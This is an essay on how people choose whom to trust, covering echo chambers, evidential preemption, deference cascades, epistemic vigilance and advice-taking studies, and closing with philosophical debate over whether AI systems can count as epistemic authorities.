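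She may still be able to assess a subtle field through an obvious one. Philip Kitcher called this "indirect calibration" in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers use its results, and anyone can see whether a reactor works or a bomb goes off. An outsider who trusts the engineers on that evidence has a reason to trust the physicists they rely on, and therefore some reason to accept those physicists' ranking of their colleagues. But the method supports only the parts of a field that others use, so a working reactor is poor evidence for a theory that no engineer needs.

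### Cognitive islands

Nguyen calls a field isolated if no other field that outsiders can judge depends on it, and he calls a field that is both subtle and isolated a cognitive island. His likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and it is hard to think of anything outside the arts that would fail if jazz critics were wrong.

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are useless to the people who need them, because only experts can recognise good moral advice and experts don't need it. The same argument implies that trained musicians have no use for one another's advice, but Nguyen is a trained musician and asks other musicians for advice all the time. He thinks Cholbi went wrong by dividing people into complete novices and complete experts. Nearly everyone is a partial expert on morality, and partial experts can recognise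 people who would help them. A teacher who must decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism can ask a friend who usually reaches the same conclusions as he does, but in moments instead of weeks. A man who knows he misjudges jokes about race can ask someone whose judgement he has found sound on other moral questions.

These people choose advisers by how much the advisers agree with them, which suggests that they could never find anyone more expert than themselves. If their own judgement is their only test, they seem bound to count any disagreement against the adviser. Nguyen replies that people can also notice how they came to agree. A student may find that his supervisor's arguments keep changing his mind and that his earlier views then look naive. A gallery visitor may find that her friend keeps pointing out details she had missed, and that she can then see why they are important.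 Both have good reason to think the other person more expert than they are.

But everything in this process depends on the person's starting judgement. Suppose that someone tests advisers on yes-or-no moral questions by comparing their answers with her own, and that everyone's errors are independent. If she is right with probability *s* and an adviser with probability *a*, they will agree with probability

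*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*).

The table applies this to a good adviser, who is right 90% of the time, and a bad one, who is right 20% of the time.

| | Agrees with the good adviser | Agrees with the bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who is right 70% of the time | 66% | 38% |
| Someone who is right 30% of the time | 34% | 62% |

The person with fairly sound judgement prefers the good adviser and improves by following him, while the person with poor judgement prefers the bad adviser. If she adopts the bad adviser's answers, her accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. She then agrees with the good adviser only 26% of the time, so he looks even worse to her than before. Both people used the same method with equal care, and both would have chosen the good adviser if they could have looked up the right answers to a few of the questions.

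Nguyen calls the second person's situation a runaway echo chamber. It threatens people who choose experts using the same beliefs they rely on those experts to check, and who have no other way of finding out that they or the experts are wrong. He stresses that people in it need not be lazy, dishonest or closed-minded. An angry racist picks an angrier racist as his guide because the guide seems to him to see clearly, and the guide confirms what he already thought. A selfish reader finds her own feelings expressed in the work of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. Experts chosen this way can improve judgement that is already roughly sound but can't correct judgement that is badly wrong.

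Experts cannot settle disputes between people who start far apart when there is no independent test of who the experts are. A patient and a sceptical relative can both accept the result of an eye test. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that there is no comparable test for moral vision, so each side in a moral dispute will choose its own experts, or accept the same list and rank it differently.

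One possible remedy is to stop choosing whom to trust and be open to influence from everybody. Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner (2014) tried this in computer models. It led the simulated people towards the truth only if the more confident ones were also more often right. Otherwise, it spread the most entrenched beliefs. Nguyen also doubts that people could ignore their own judgement so thoroughly, and he concludes that runaway echo chambers are "inevitable and inescapable" on cognitive islands.

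That seems too pessimistic about morality. In the example above, a person goes astray only if she is wrong more often than right across all the questions she uses to test her advisers. Someone who is badly wrong about race but right about honesty, promises and cruelty could still choose good advisers by their answers to those other questions. They could then correct her about race, as in Nguyen's own case of the man with the tasteless jokes. Moral beliefs also draw support from factual ones. White supremacists make claims about intelligence and history that outsiders can test, or can trust other people to test. A believer who gives up the factual claim may keep the moral one, but he will have less support for it.

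The analysis may apply well beyond morality. Nguyen quotes the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that every academic discipline is at least subtle. A university dean can't judge job candidates in another field and has to rely on the department, whose members often count publications instead of reading them. Millgram also blames the mortgage crash partly on how hard it was for outsiders to check high finance. Everyone could see the crash, so finance was not strictly isolated, but that test came too late to be of much use. Nguyen suggests calling such a field a "cognitive swamp".

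### Communities that lack information and communities that distrust it

Many false beliefs persist even in domains where outsiders can test claims reasonably well, at least indirectly, such as vaccines and the climate. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen describes two ways a community can remain wrong about such things, and he thinks most writers confuse the two.

In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from some relevant sources. Nobody has to intend this. Someone who gets the news from friends online will hear mostly from people like himself, because he chose them for their company. If his friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, he might learn about every new opera but not that his country is becoming fascist. He has no reason to distrust other sources, so hearing from one can be enough to correct him.

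An echo chamber is a community whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. Members must accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to trust insiders far more than anyone else. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Fox News and the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, gave familiar words private meanings, and explained opposing views in ways that impugned the integrity of anyone who held them. His followers were free to read other newspapers, but he had already given them a reason to disbelieve what they found there, so more exposure could even strengthen their beliefs.

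Levy's remedy of improving people's sources therefore works only in some communities. Clearer leaflets from a public health agency will inform people who have heard nothing about a vaccine. But people who think the agency is lying will not believe the leaflets, and may take them as a sign that it is trying harder to deceive them.

Jamieson and Cappella blamed echo chambers partly on the audience's preference for comfort over criticism. Some philosophers think that ordinary good reasoning can be enough to produce one. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, starts from the common view that people should become less confident when their equals disagree with them, which implies that they should become more confident when their equals agree. Moderately like-minded people who talk to one another will then all become more confident, and it will take more evidence to change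 any of their minds. Begby adds that when public debate contains a lot of deliberate falsehood, people have to decide whom to listen to, and an echo chamber may be part of their best protection.

Hales (2025), in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, describes a similar process as a cycle. When members of a group lean towards a claim, the majority is more likely to favour it than the average member is. If each of five people has a 60% chance of favouring a claim, the majority will favour it 68% of the time. Members who respect the group raise their confidence to match, which strengthens the group's position further, and the cycle repeats. Their growing conviction later leads them to distrust outsiders. Hales also points out that such a group benefits its members if its initial view was true.

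The first step of this cycle can be rational, but the later ones are harder to defend. A member who learns that four others share her opinion gains new evidence for it. If the four then become more confident because she and the others agreed with them, their added confidence is not further evidence, because it comes from agreement she has already counted. Members who keep raising their confidence in response are counting the same evidence repeatedly. Good reasoning can therefore explain why a like-minded group becomes more confident, but not why it becomes certain.

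### Warnings about what others will say

Leaders who want to keep their followers often tell them what the other side is going to say. Begby introduced the term "evidential preemption", in an article of that name, for making a claim while warning that other people will say the opposite. The term is unrelated to the preemption view. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, repeats one of Begby's examples, in which the broadcaster Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly said that Obama would blame the recession he inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the high cost of doing business. Viewers who later heard Obama mention the recession had already heard O'Reilly reject that explanation.

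The technique can persuade people, and Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that it can also make it rational for them to disregard what they hear later. Begby reasons that anyone who is justified in believing a speaker is normally also justified in assuming that the speaker formed the belief from a large and representative sample of the evidence. A listener who trusts O'Reilly about wages must therefore trust him to have taken the recession into account. She can't consistently accept his conclusion and reject his warning, because her reasons for trusting him apply to both.

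His other argument comes from Bayesian probability theory, which describes how new evidence should change a person's confidence. Other things being equal, evidence has more effect the less a person expected it. Someone who is sure it will rain learns nothing about the climate from seeing the rain. A speaker who predicts opposing testimony leads listeners to expect it, so it should have little effect when they hear it.

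Thomas Kelly objects that Begby's account makes rational belief depend on accidents of timing. In his example, Smith and Jones are equally expert but disagree, and each is ready to warn listeners about the other. A coin toss decides which of them a listener meets first. If warnings work as Begby says, she should end up believing Smith after heads and Jones after tails, though she has heard the same two experts say the same things. Kelly thinks this comes close to refuting the account. He also defends a general principle that the order in which people receive evidence doesn't affect what they should believe.

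Begby concedes the point about the coin toss, where the listener knows that luck decided whom she met first, but he doubts that the general principle holds when some of the evidence is about how reliable other evidence is. He also says that timing isn't essential, because a speaker can answer testimony the listener has already heard with "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" He thinks the technique is strongest when the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones.

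Butzer also rejects the technique, but for a different reason. He argues that a warning is evidence against the speaker because it reveals that other people disagree. If a passer-by says that it is 2 p.m. but that others will say 4 p.m., the listener should trust her less than if she had only told him the time. Begby responds to such cases that a warning needs a background of conflict, so that the listener can see why others might be wrong or might want to mislead him. Butzer therefore turns to abortion law, where conflict is common, and argues that a stranger's warning about what others will say of the Supreme Court is still worthless. If a professor of constitutional law gives the same warning, the listener may reasonably ignore pundits who disagree with her, but he could have done so without the warning because she knows more than they do. If an equally eminent professor disagrees with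 her, the warning gives the listener no reason to side with her.

An example shows where the Bayesian argument fails. Suppose a listener is 90% sure of a claim because Smith has made it, and thinks Jones is four times as likely to deny the claim if it is false as if it is true. If Jones denies it and Smith has not warned her to expect this, her confidence should drop to 69%. If Smith has warned her, and she was sure his prediction was right, then Begby is correct that her confidence should not change when Jones speaks. But it should already have dropped to 69% at the warning, when she learned that Jones disagreed. The warning changes only when she should adjust her confidence. If she was less than sure of Smith's prediction, she should make part of the adjustment at the warning and the rest when Jones speaks.

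Butzer's conclusion needs one exception. A warning about a particular fact, as opposed to a warning that people disagree, can be informative. If the dermatologist says, "You may tell me that the mole hasn't changed, but I still think it is cancerous", the patient learns that the diagnosis already takes that fact into account. The warning still depends on her trust in the dermatologist's judgement, as Butzer would expect. But without the warning, the unchanged mole would have given her good reason to be less confident in the diagnosis.

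Even if Butzer is otherwise right, a speaker can protect a claim by discrediting the people who will deny it. In the example, Smith can tell the listener that Jones would deny the claim whether or not it was true, perhaps by saying that someone pays Jones to deny it. If she believes this, she should stay at 90% when Jones denies the claim. Begby treats this discrediting of sources as a separate form of evidential preemption, and Butzer leaves it out of his argument. Nguyen found the same technique in echo chambers. It works only on listeners who already trust Smith more than Jones, but once it has worked, they will also discount what Jones says on other subjects.

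Butzer's argument also offers a different explanation of why some audiences are hard to reach. Butzer suggests that O'Reilly's warnings worked because his viewers already considered him an excellent source, and that they would have dismissed Obama's explanation anyway. They might have listened to Sean Hannity, another Fox presenter, if he had disagreed with O'Reilly and they trusted Hannity more. If Butzer is right, teaching people to see through the phrase "they will tell you" would achieve little by itself, because what matters is how they came to trust the speaker so much more than everyone else.

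### Choosing authorities by their following

People who cannot check a claim often trust a speaker because other people do. *Dangers of deference*, a forum post from September 2022, accepts that deferring is often sensible but lists ways it can harm a group. People who adopt a belief from someone else usually don't learn the detailed reasons for it, so they cannot tell which new facts should change it. They also have less reason to look for new facts, because they expect to defer whatever they find. Members of a group that defers a great deal make the same mistakes and leave many possibilities unexplored. The post argues that all these effects become stronger when people choose whom to defer to by how many others already defer to them, and that deference then leads to more deference.

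The post offers no data, but a simple model supports the point about choosing. Suppose two authorities start with one follower each, and newcomers arrive one at a time, joining each authority with a probability equal to its current share of followers. However many people join, every possible division of the newcomers between the two is equally likely. The less accurate authority is therefore as likely as the other to end up with more followers, and the final split depends mainly on which authority the first few newcomers happened to join. Later arrivals who take a large following as a sign of quality are mistaken.

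A few people who don't just copy earlier choices can change this. If one newcomer in ten checks the authorities' track records and always joins the better one, the worse authority's share averages 27% after 1,000 newcomers, compared with 50% if no one checks. The improvement is slow because the other nine in ten still copy earlier choices, including the bad ones. It also requires records that newcomers can read, which a cognitive island lacks, and people willing to make the effort to read them when most of the benefit goes to others.

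The post advises people to give real weight to what they can see for themselves, even while they defer. One commenter suggests that researchers should defer mainly about which questions are worth investigating, and then investigate them with their own judgement. Another replies that deferring on beliefs saves so much effort, and probably leads to so many more correct beliefs, that it is worth the drawbacks as long as people choose mainstream thinkers over contrarians. That advice is sound where mainstream thinkers gained their followings by being right, but where those followings grew as they do in the model, their size is no evidence that the thinkers are accurate.

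## The case that people filter what authorities tell them

In the model of two rival authorities, most newcomers copy earlier choices without asking whether either authority deserves their trust. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people are seldom so careless. The title refers to mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. Hugo Mercier, one of the group, reviewed the evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are too hard to influence and reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

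The argument starts from evolution. A speaker often gains when listeners believe her, whether or not she is telling the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would deceive them whenever they could gain by it, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore what they heard. Since people still listen to one another, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone watches everyone else. But listeners could benefit on average and still make serious mistakes about subjects their ancestors never had to judge, such as vaccine trials.

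### Checking the speaker and the message

According to this view, listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and means well. The answers can vary with the subject and the occasion. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints in general, but may not be when she is selling one.

Listeners also compare what they are told with what they already believe. Suppose Andy thinks that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. To understand her, Andy has to think about Gil, which reminds him that doctors train for many years. He must now either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little effort, because people use only the beliefs that came to mind as they worked out what the speaker meant.

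Millar's advice to avoid false material relied partly on Daniel Gilbert's work, which seemed to show that people believe what they hear before they examine it. In another of Gilbert's experiments, people read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the readers had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Hasson and colleagues used statements that would tell readers something if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues' reply is weaker against Gilbert's crime experiment, because readers judging a criminal had an obvious reason to care which statements were irrelevant.

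Studies of children suggest that vigilance starts early. Infants notice at 16 months when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind, and most of them trust what they see over a series of adults who all give the same wrong answer. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. These are mostly simple tests in which the child can see who was right.

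Adults are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the liar is three years old. Willis and Todorov found that when people saw a face for a tenth of a second, their ratings of its trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that people look for goodwill almost at once, but not that they can recognise it.

### How much weight people give to advice

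Psychologists usually study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. A person who guesses that an orange has 40 calories, hears 80 and settles on 50 has moved 25% of the way towards the advice. This percentage is called the weight of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

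Whether these weights are too low depends on how good the advice was. *Context of advice*, a chapter of a 2021 Oxford thesis, points out that equal weighting is right only if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the person being advised. Advice from a random number generator, for example, should get no weight.

A calculation shows when underweighting advice makes a person's final answer less accurate. Suppose her estimate and her adviser's have independent errors, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and her own has an average squared error of 1. The table gives the average squared error of her final answer.

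| | Equally good adviser | Adviser whose errors are half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives it the weight people typically give (37% or 48%) | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Gives it the best weight (50% or 80%) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Adopts the adviser's answer | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The typical person gets nearly all the available benefit from an adviser who is as good as she is, but when the adviser is much better, she does worse than if she had deferred. This supports the preemption view as practical advice, although she would do better still by giving her own estimate a small weight.

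In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) could measure how much weight people should have given advice because they built the advisers themselves. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers. The researchers modelled the advisers on each participant's performance, and made one of them 20 percentage points more accurate. Participants relied more on better advisers, but they still gave their own judgement too much weight, and this hurt them most when the adviser was good. They did so even in a second experiment, where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were.

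People may underweight advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, build on this idea, which would make some underweighting reasonable. But *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports experiments that secretly presented people's own earlier answers as advice and someone else's answers as their own. People favoured whichever answer they thought was theirs, although they should have had better access to the reasons for the answer they had actually given. People also respond too little to the number of advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that two, four or eight advisers get about the same total weight. If everyone were equally good and their errors were independent, two advisers would deserve 67% of the weight and eight would deserve 89%.

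*Social information use and social information waste*, a 2021 review, found at least 45 studies in which people clearly gave too little weight to information from others. This is good evidence that people don't defer automatically, but weaker evidence that they filter well. In Bailey and colleagues' data, the difference between advisers who sounded good and those who sounded bad was only 16 percentage points. People who filtered well would have separated the two groups more, unless the supposedly bad advisers were still worth listening to.

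### Whether people follow others when they should

Economists have tested the same tendency with a guessing game. The experimenter secretly chooses state A or state B and gives each player a private clue that is right, say, two-thirds of the time. Players guess in turn, seeing earlier guesses but not the clues behind them, and earn money for a right answer. Suppose a player's clue points to B, but two people before her guessed A, each following their own clue. Their guesses make A four times as likely as B, and her clue cuts that to twice as likely, so she should be 67% sure of A and guess against her own clue.

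Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* He looked at how often the private clue was wrong in each kind of situation. Players should have abandoned their clue and followed others whenever it was more likely wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds against the clue were above two to one, so the player in the example would be about as likely to stick with her clue as to abandon it. When players should have followed others, most of their choices were mistakes.

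Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker had. They objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the clues from the data, although the experimenters had told the players the true figures. If bad luck makes the clues in one experiment wrong unusually often, players who trust the stated odds look stubborn when they are being sensible. Using the true figures to analyse 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that players chose correctly 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own clue. Because many of the mistakes lost them little money, players earned 87% of what perfect choices would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own clue. Ziegelmeyer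 and colleagues also cite their later experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People in these games do tend to trust themselves too much, but this loses them less money than Weizsäcker's figures suggest.

### People with no evidence of their own

In nearly all these experiments, people had some information of their own to compare with the advice, such as a clue, a glimpse of the dots or a rough idea of what is in an orange. A patient told she needs a particular drug may have no such information. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people discounted advice less when they were less confident in their own estimates. Someone with no opinion might therefore defer almost completely, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether she would choose the right person to defer to.

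Players in the laboratory also risk very little by trusting a stranger. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the Oxford thesis, suggests that a habit of discounting advice may be sensible where other people exploit trust, even though it costs money in an experiment. Harkness (2020), writing about Mercier's book, mentions Toshio Yamagishi's finding that the people most inclined to trust others were also the best at telling whom to trust, perhaps because they had learned from being let down. But people can learn this way only if they find out that someone has let them down, and the man who takes a pill to prevent a heart attack never finds out whether the advice to take it was wrong.

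Checking a message for plausibility also works badly when the truth is surprising. Suppose a source is nine times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. A listener who starts 50% sure of the claim should end up 90% sure, but one who starts at 1% should reach only 8%. If she started at 1% because of a mistaken intuition, as most people would with the rope around the equator, she will reject the truth even though she reasoned correctly from what she believed. She may also lower her opinion of the source, so an expert who tells her several surprising truths could start to look like a crank. Mercier accepts that people's intuitions are systematically wrong on some subjects. The earth looks flat, and it seems obvious that our distant ancestors were not fish.

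Sperber and colleagues make the larger concession that vigilance, which they think developed for conversation, does not suit information that spreads through a whole population. People rarely notice when many witnesses are repeating a single source, and they often accept someone's reputation only because others accept it. An authority with an inflated reputation can then say things that listeners would reject from anyone else, because they assume the authority understands some deeper meaning. This concession covers a large share of uncheckable claims, so the theory fits advice from a neighbour much better than trust in a distant expert or guru.

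### Goodwill and the rejection of climate science

Even a filter that works well can lead people to the wrong authority. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, uses the same two cues, competence and goodwill, to explain why many American conservatives reject climate science. Ignorance explains little of it, because conservatives who know more science and reason better are more likely to reject the consensus. Levy argues that people treat shared values as a sign of goodwill, which is reasonable because people who share their values are likely to promote what they care about. Once climate change became a party issue, scientists who affirmed it sounded to conservatives like political opponents, so they no longer seemed to have goodwill, even though they still seemed competent.

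Some experiments show that the speaker's side can matter a lot. Israelis and Palestinians rated the same peace proposal quite differently depending on which side they thought had written it. American liberals and conservatives judged welfare policies more by the party that supposedly backed them than by their content. Content still matters, since people who strongly favour markets dislike limits on them. But Levy notes that American conservatives and liberals did not divide over the environment until fairly recently, which suggests that the political split came first.

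Levy and Mercier agree about the cues but draw different lessons from them. Mercier stresses how often people refuse to defer, whereas Levy argues that climate sceptics defer as much as anyone, to commentators and maverick scientists whom they judge to be well-meaning. Levy's account fits this case better, because few sceptics could have worked out their objections alone. It also shows that vigilance does not protect people from echo chambers, since members' own caution helps to keep them there.

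### False beliefs that cost the believer little

If people are as cautious as Mercier argues, he has to explain why some believe that the earth is flat or that politicians run a child sex ring from a pizzeria. Part of his answer is that many such beliefs have little effect on what people do. In UnHerd's account of his book, even vocal flat-earthers keep the belief apart from the rest of their lives. The pizzeria rumour, known as Pizzagate, spread before the 2016 American election. According to Miller, in *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, millions of people passed it on, but only one man burst into the pizzeria with a rifle to find the supposed dungeon. The others did not behave like people who thought that children were being abused down the road.

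Such beliefs might survive because believers gain little by checking them. If being right about the shape of the earth is worth 1 instead of 100 to someone who never navigates by it, the check that gained 8 in the first section gains 0.08, and almost any check would take more effort than that is worth.

Mercier adds that people make claims for reasons other than believing them, such as to amuse, annoy or show loyalty. An absurd claim can show loyalty better than a sensible one, because outsiders would agree with the sensible one too. Sperber and colleagues similarly suggest that what matters to some believers is whom they share an idea with. Levy explained the QAnon poll in much the same way.

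But inaction is weak evidence that a belief is insincere. Most people who sincerely believe that atrocities are happening abroad do nothing about them either. People also act on some false beliefs that seriously harm them, as patients did for centuries when they let doctors bleed them. Pascal Boyer is sympathetic to the theory, but his *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, in Cognition and Culture, describes committed believers who kept dissenters out of their meetings and avoided even a neutral observer. He thinks they seem to have replaced vigilance with recklessness. A false belief can also harm other people far more than the person who holds it. One voter who is wrong about the climate loses almost nothing as a result, but millions of such voters can change what a government does.

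Mercier also argues that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, a review of his book, reports his view that advertising and propaganda have little effect without a credible source and good reasons. He concedes that advertisements can shift people between nearly identical brands of soda, because the choice makes no difference to them. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that this isn't gullibility, but replies that manipulators can exploit it. This reply is stronger for claims people can't check, because someone who can't judge two climatologists' arguments may see little difference between them. A small cue may then decide which one they believe, even though the choice matters a great deal.

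### What the theory predicts about correction

If people mainly defer, a correction should work when it comes from someone they regard as an authority. If they live in an echo chamber, a correction from outside it should fail. The vigilance theory agrees that trust matters, but divides it into competence and goodwill, so people should reject a correction from an expert they respect but think hostile. They should accept a correction from an opponent if it is awkward for the opponent's own side, because the opponent has no obvious motive to invent it. This fits a study by Adam Berinsky, cited by Levy, in which both conservatives and liberals became less likely to believe false rumours about President Obama's health care law when conservatives corrected them.

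The theory also predicts that a good argument can change the minds of people who can follow it, even if they don't trust the person making it. Psychologists have tested this with a puzzle in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check an "if... then" rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, compared with about 70% after discussing it in groups, and transcripts show that arguments made the difference. But anyone can see that the puzzle's answer is right once someone explains it, while few people could judge a climate model that way. On uncheckable claims, the people who can judge an argument without trusting its source are mostly those who already know something about the subject.

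The most distinctive prediction is that when two people take the same false belief from the same authority, the one who has to act on it will accept a correction more quickly. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate her child, for example, should look harder at the evidence than a childless man who argues about vaccines online. If he argues mainly to show which side he is on, evidence may not change what he says, though he might still take the vaccine himself. To test this, researchers need to record what people do after a correction as well as what they say they believe.

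## Whether AI systems are authorities and how much weight their answers deserve

A parent who wonders whether to vaccinate her child can now ask a chatbot as well as a doctor. According to the vigilance theory, she will consider whether the source is competent and has good intentions, but it is unclear whether an AI system can have intentions. Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by estimating, from their training data, what is likely to come next. Other AI systems do one narrow job, such as looking for tumours in scans. Philosophers disagree about whether either kind can be an epistemic authority.

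### Authority without beliefs

On the usual view, authorities know much more than the people who defer to them. Knowing something requires believing it, so if AI systems have no beliefs, they can't be authorities. Rico Hauswald resists this conclusion in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) because people's dealings with AI systems resemble their dealings with human authorities in many ways. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald considers three responses: deny that the systems are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority.

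Hauswald redefines deference to a system as treating its output as a sign that a claim is true, strong enough to justify believing it. The output deserves this treatment if it is reliably connected to the truth. Like a thermometer, the system doesn't need beliefs, because what matters is the job it does for its user.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably show its age, so they would count as an authority on it. One of Jäger's definitions, quoted by Lange (2025) in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, would exclude the tree because it requires an authority to be able and prepared to help someone reach her goals. Bell is right about the word "authority", but the objection does little harm to Hauswald's main point, because someone who wants to know a tree's age should accept the age that the rings show, whether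 or not they count as an authority.

### Understanding, truth and accountability

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show. According to *New Publication*, a summary of their article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI systems only weak authority in certain contexts. They also argue that a person who uses a system successfully can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows what her scanning software tends to miss might form such a hybrid. A patient alone with a chatbot rarely would, because she can't supply the understanding that the system lacks.

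This is more convincing as an account of expertise than as a guide to belief. If a patient knows only that her source is right about moles 90% of the time, she should be 90% confident in its verdict, whether the source is software or a dermatologist. Robertson (2025) similarly argues in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that people can trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have sound evidence from its past performance. Understanding matters more in unusual cases, because someone who knows why a rule works can often see when it doesn't apply. A good record on ordinary moles is weak evidence of how well a system will judge a strange one.

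Mizrahi gives two reasons for refusing AI systems the respect owed to authorities. The first is that language models may be "bullshit machines". Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, use "bullshit" for talk produced without regard for whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that such talk can't be a reliable sign of the truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true, but argues that they need not answer this way if they have suitable guardrails.

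Mizrahi is too quick to infer unreliability from indifference to the truth. A thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, and people trust it because they can test it. Indifference is more worrying when nobody has tested the system. A conscientious doctor will usually admit when a question is beyond her competence, while a system with no regard for truth may keep answering.

In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) thinks people can learn even from bullshit if they can check it. In a passage reprinted by Philosophy News, he imagines making up a remark about a Monet painting, which leads a listener to look again and notice something that is really there. But when an insomniac friend says he slept for three hours, the listener can only consider what the friend said and why. Most medical answers are more like the friend's report, because a patient can't find out whether a drug is safe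 for her by thinking harder about the answer.

Mizrahi's other reason is that language models can't take responsibility for their answers. A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, so patients have some reason to expect her to be careful. *Living with Uncertainty* argues, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that people can hold developers responsible for what their opaque systems produce. That would provide much of what a doctor's accountability does, as long as developers lose something when the answers are wrong. A source also doesn't have to be accountable at the time someone defers to it, since students reasonably rely on textbooks by authors who have died.

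### Instruments, experts and testifiers

AI systems that aren't experts might be instruments, like microscopes. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticises the argument that laypeople may trust AI systems as they trust human experts because both are "black boxes" whose workings laypeople can't see. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They add that the same system can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

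Freiman (2023) thinks that learning from conversational AI is neither like reading an instrument nor like receiving ordinary testimony. People learn from an instrument by reading signs, such as the position of a needle, whereas a chatbot answers in ordinary language. But its answer is not ordinary testimony either, because most philosophers think that testifying requires an intention to communicate. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, finds that the role of instruments is also becoming less clear in laboratories, where instruments that learn from data now make inferences that scientists used to make.

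The choice of label matters mainly because it affects which questions people ask. People ask who calibrated an instrument and over what range it works. They ask experts for their reasons, and look for motives that might bias them. Users of an AI system need to ask all these questions, which supports Majszak and Sartori's view.

Bell would model AI systems as testifiers without changing the definitions. This means reasoning about a system as if it were a human speaker, after checking that the two are alike in the features that matter to the question and that no known difference undermines the comparison. Someone choosing between two AI systems could then use Goldman's tests for choosing between two experts, such as comparing their track records and looking for signs of bias. Bell accepts that the method is less useful when the answer depends on how a system works inside. The track-record test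 also carries over to AI systems less well than he suggests, because a chatbot's past results may come from a model that its developer has since replaced.

Bell's main example is Amber Ross's argument of 2024 that people may sometimes defer to opaque AI. Ross starts from three minimal conditions that she finds in Hardwig: the layperson hasn't done the expert's reasoning, couldn't do it, and can't judge the evidence. For AI, these become:

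- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale;
- transparent models can't practically do it;
- nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available.

These conditions show why someone might need an opaque system, but a system that guessed at random could meet all three. Ross presents them only as minimal conditions. Believing the output is justified only if there is evidence that the system is usually right.

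### Lange's case for default deference

Lange asks how much weight users should give an AI system's output once the system has proved more reliable than they are. He first considers "AI preemptionism", which extends the preemption view to AI systems and rests on the same track record argument.

Lange thinks the argument has extra appeal for AI because some narrow systems don't get tired, are free of certain human biases, give more consistent answers, and can improve faster than a person. He also says that AI systems are free from social and economic pressures. That is true only in a limited sense, because the companies that build them are under plenty of pressure, and Lange himself acknowledges the market's push for quick and cheap releases.

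He still rejects the view, because he thinks AI strengthens three familiar objections to preemption. The first is that people will defer uncritically. A user impressed by a system's record may assume that its answers already reflect everything she knows. This mistake is easier to avoid with a chatbot than with software that processes a patient's whole medical record, because a chatbot user can see what she left out of her question.

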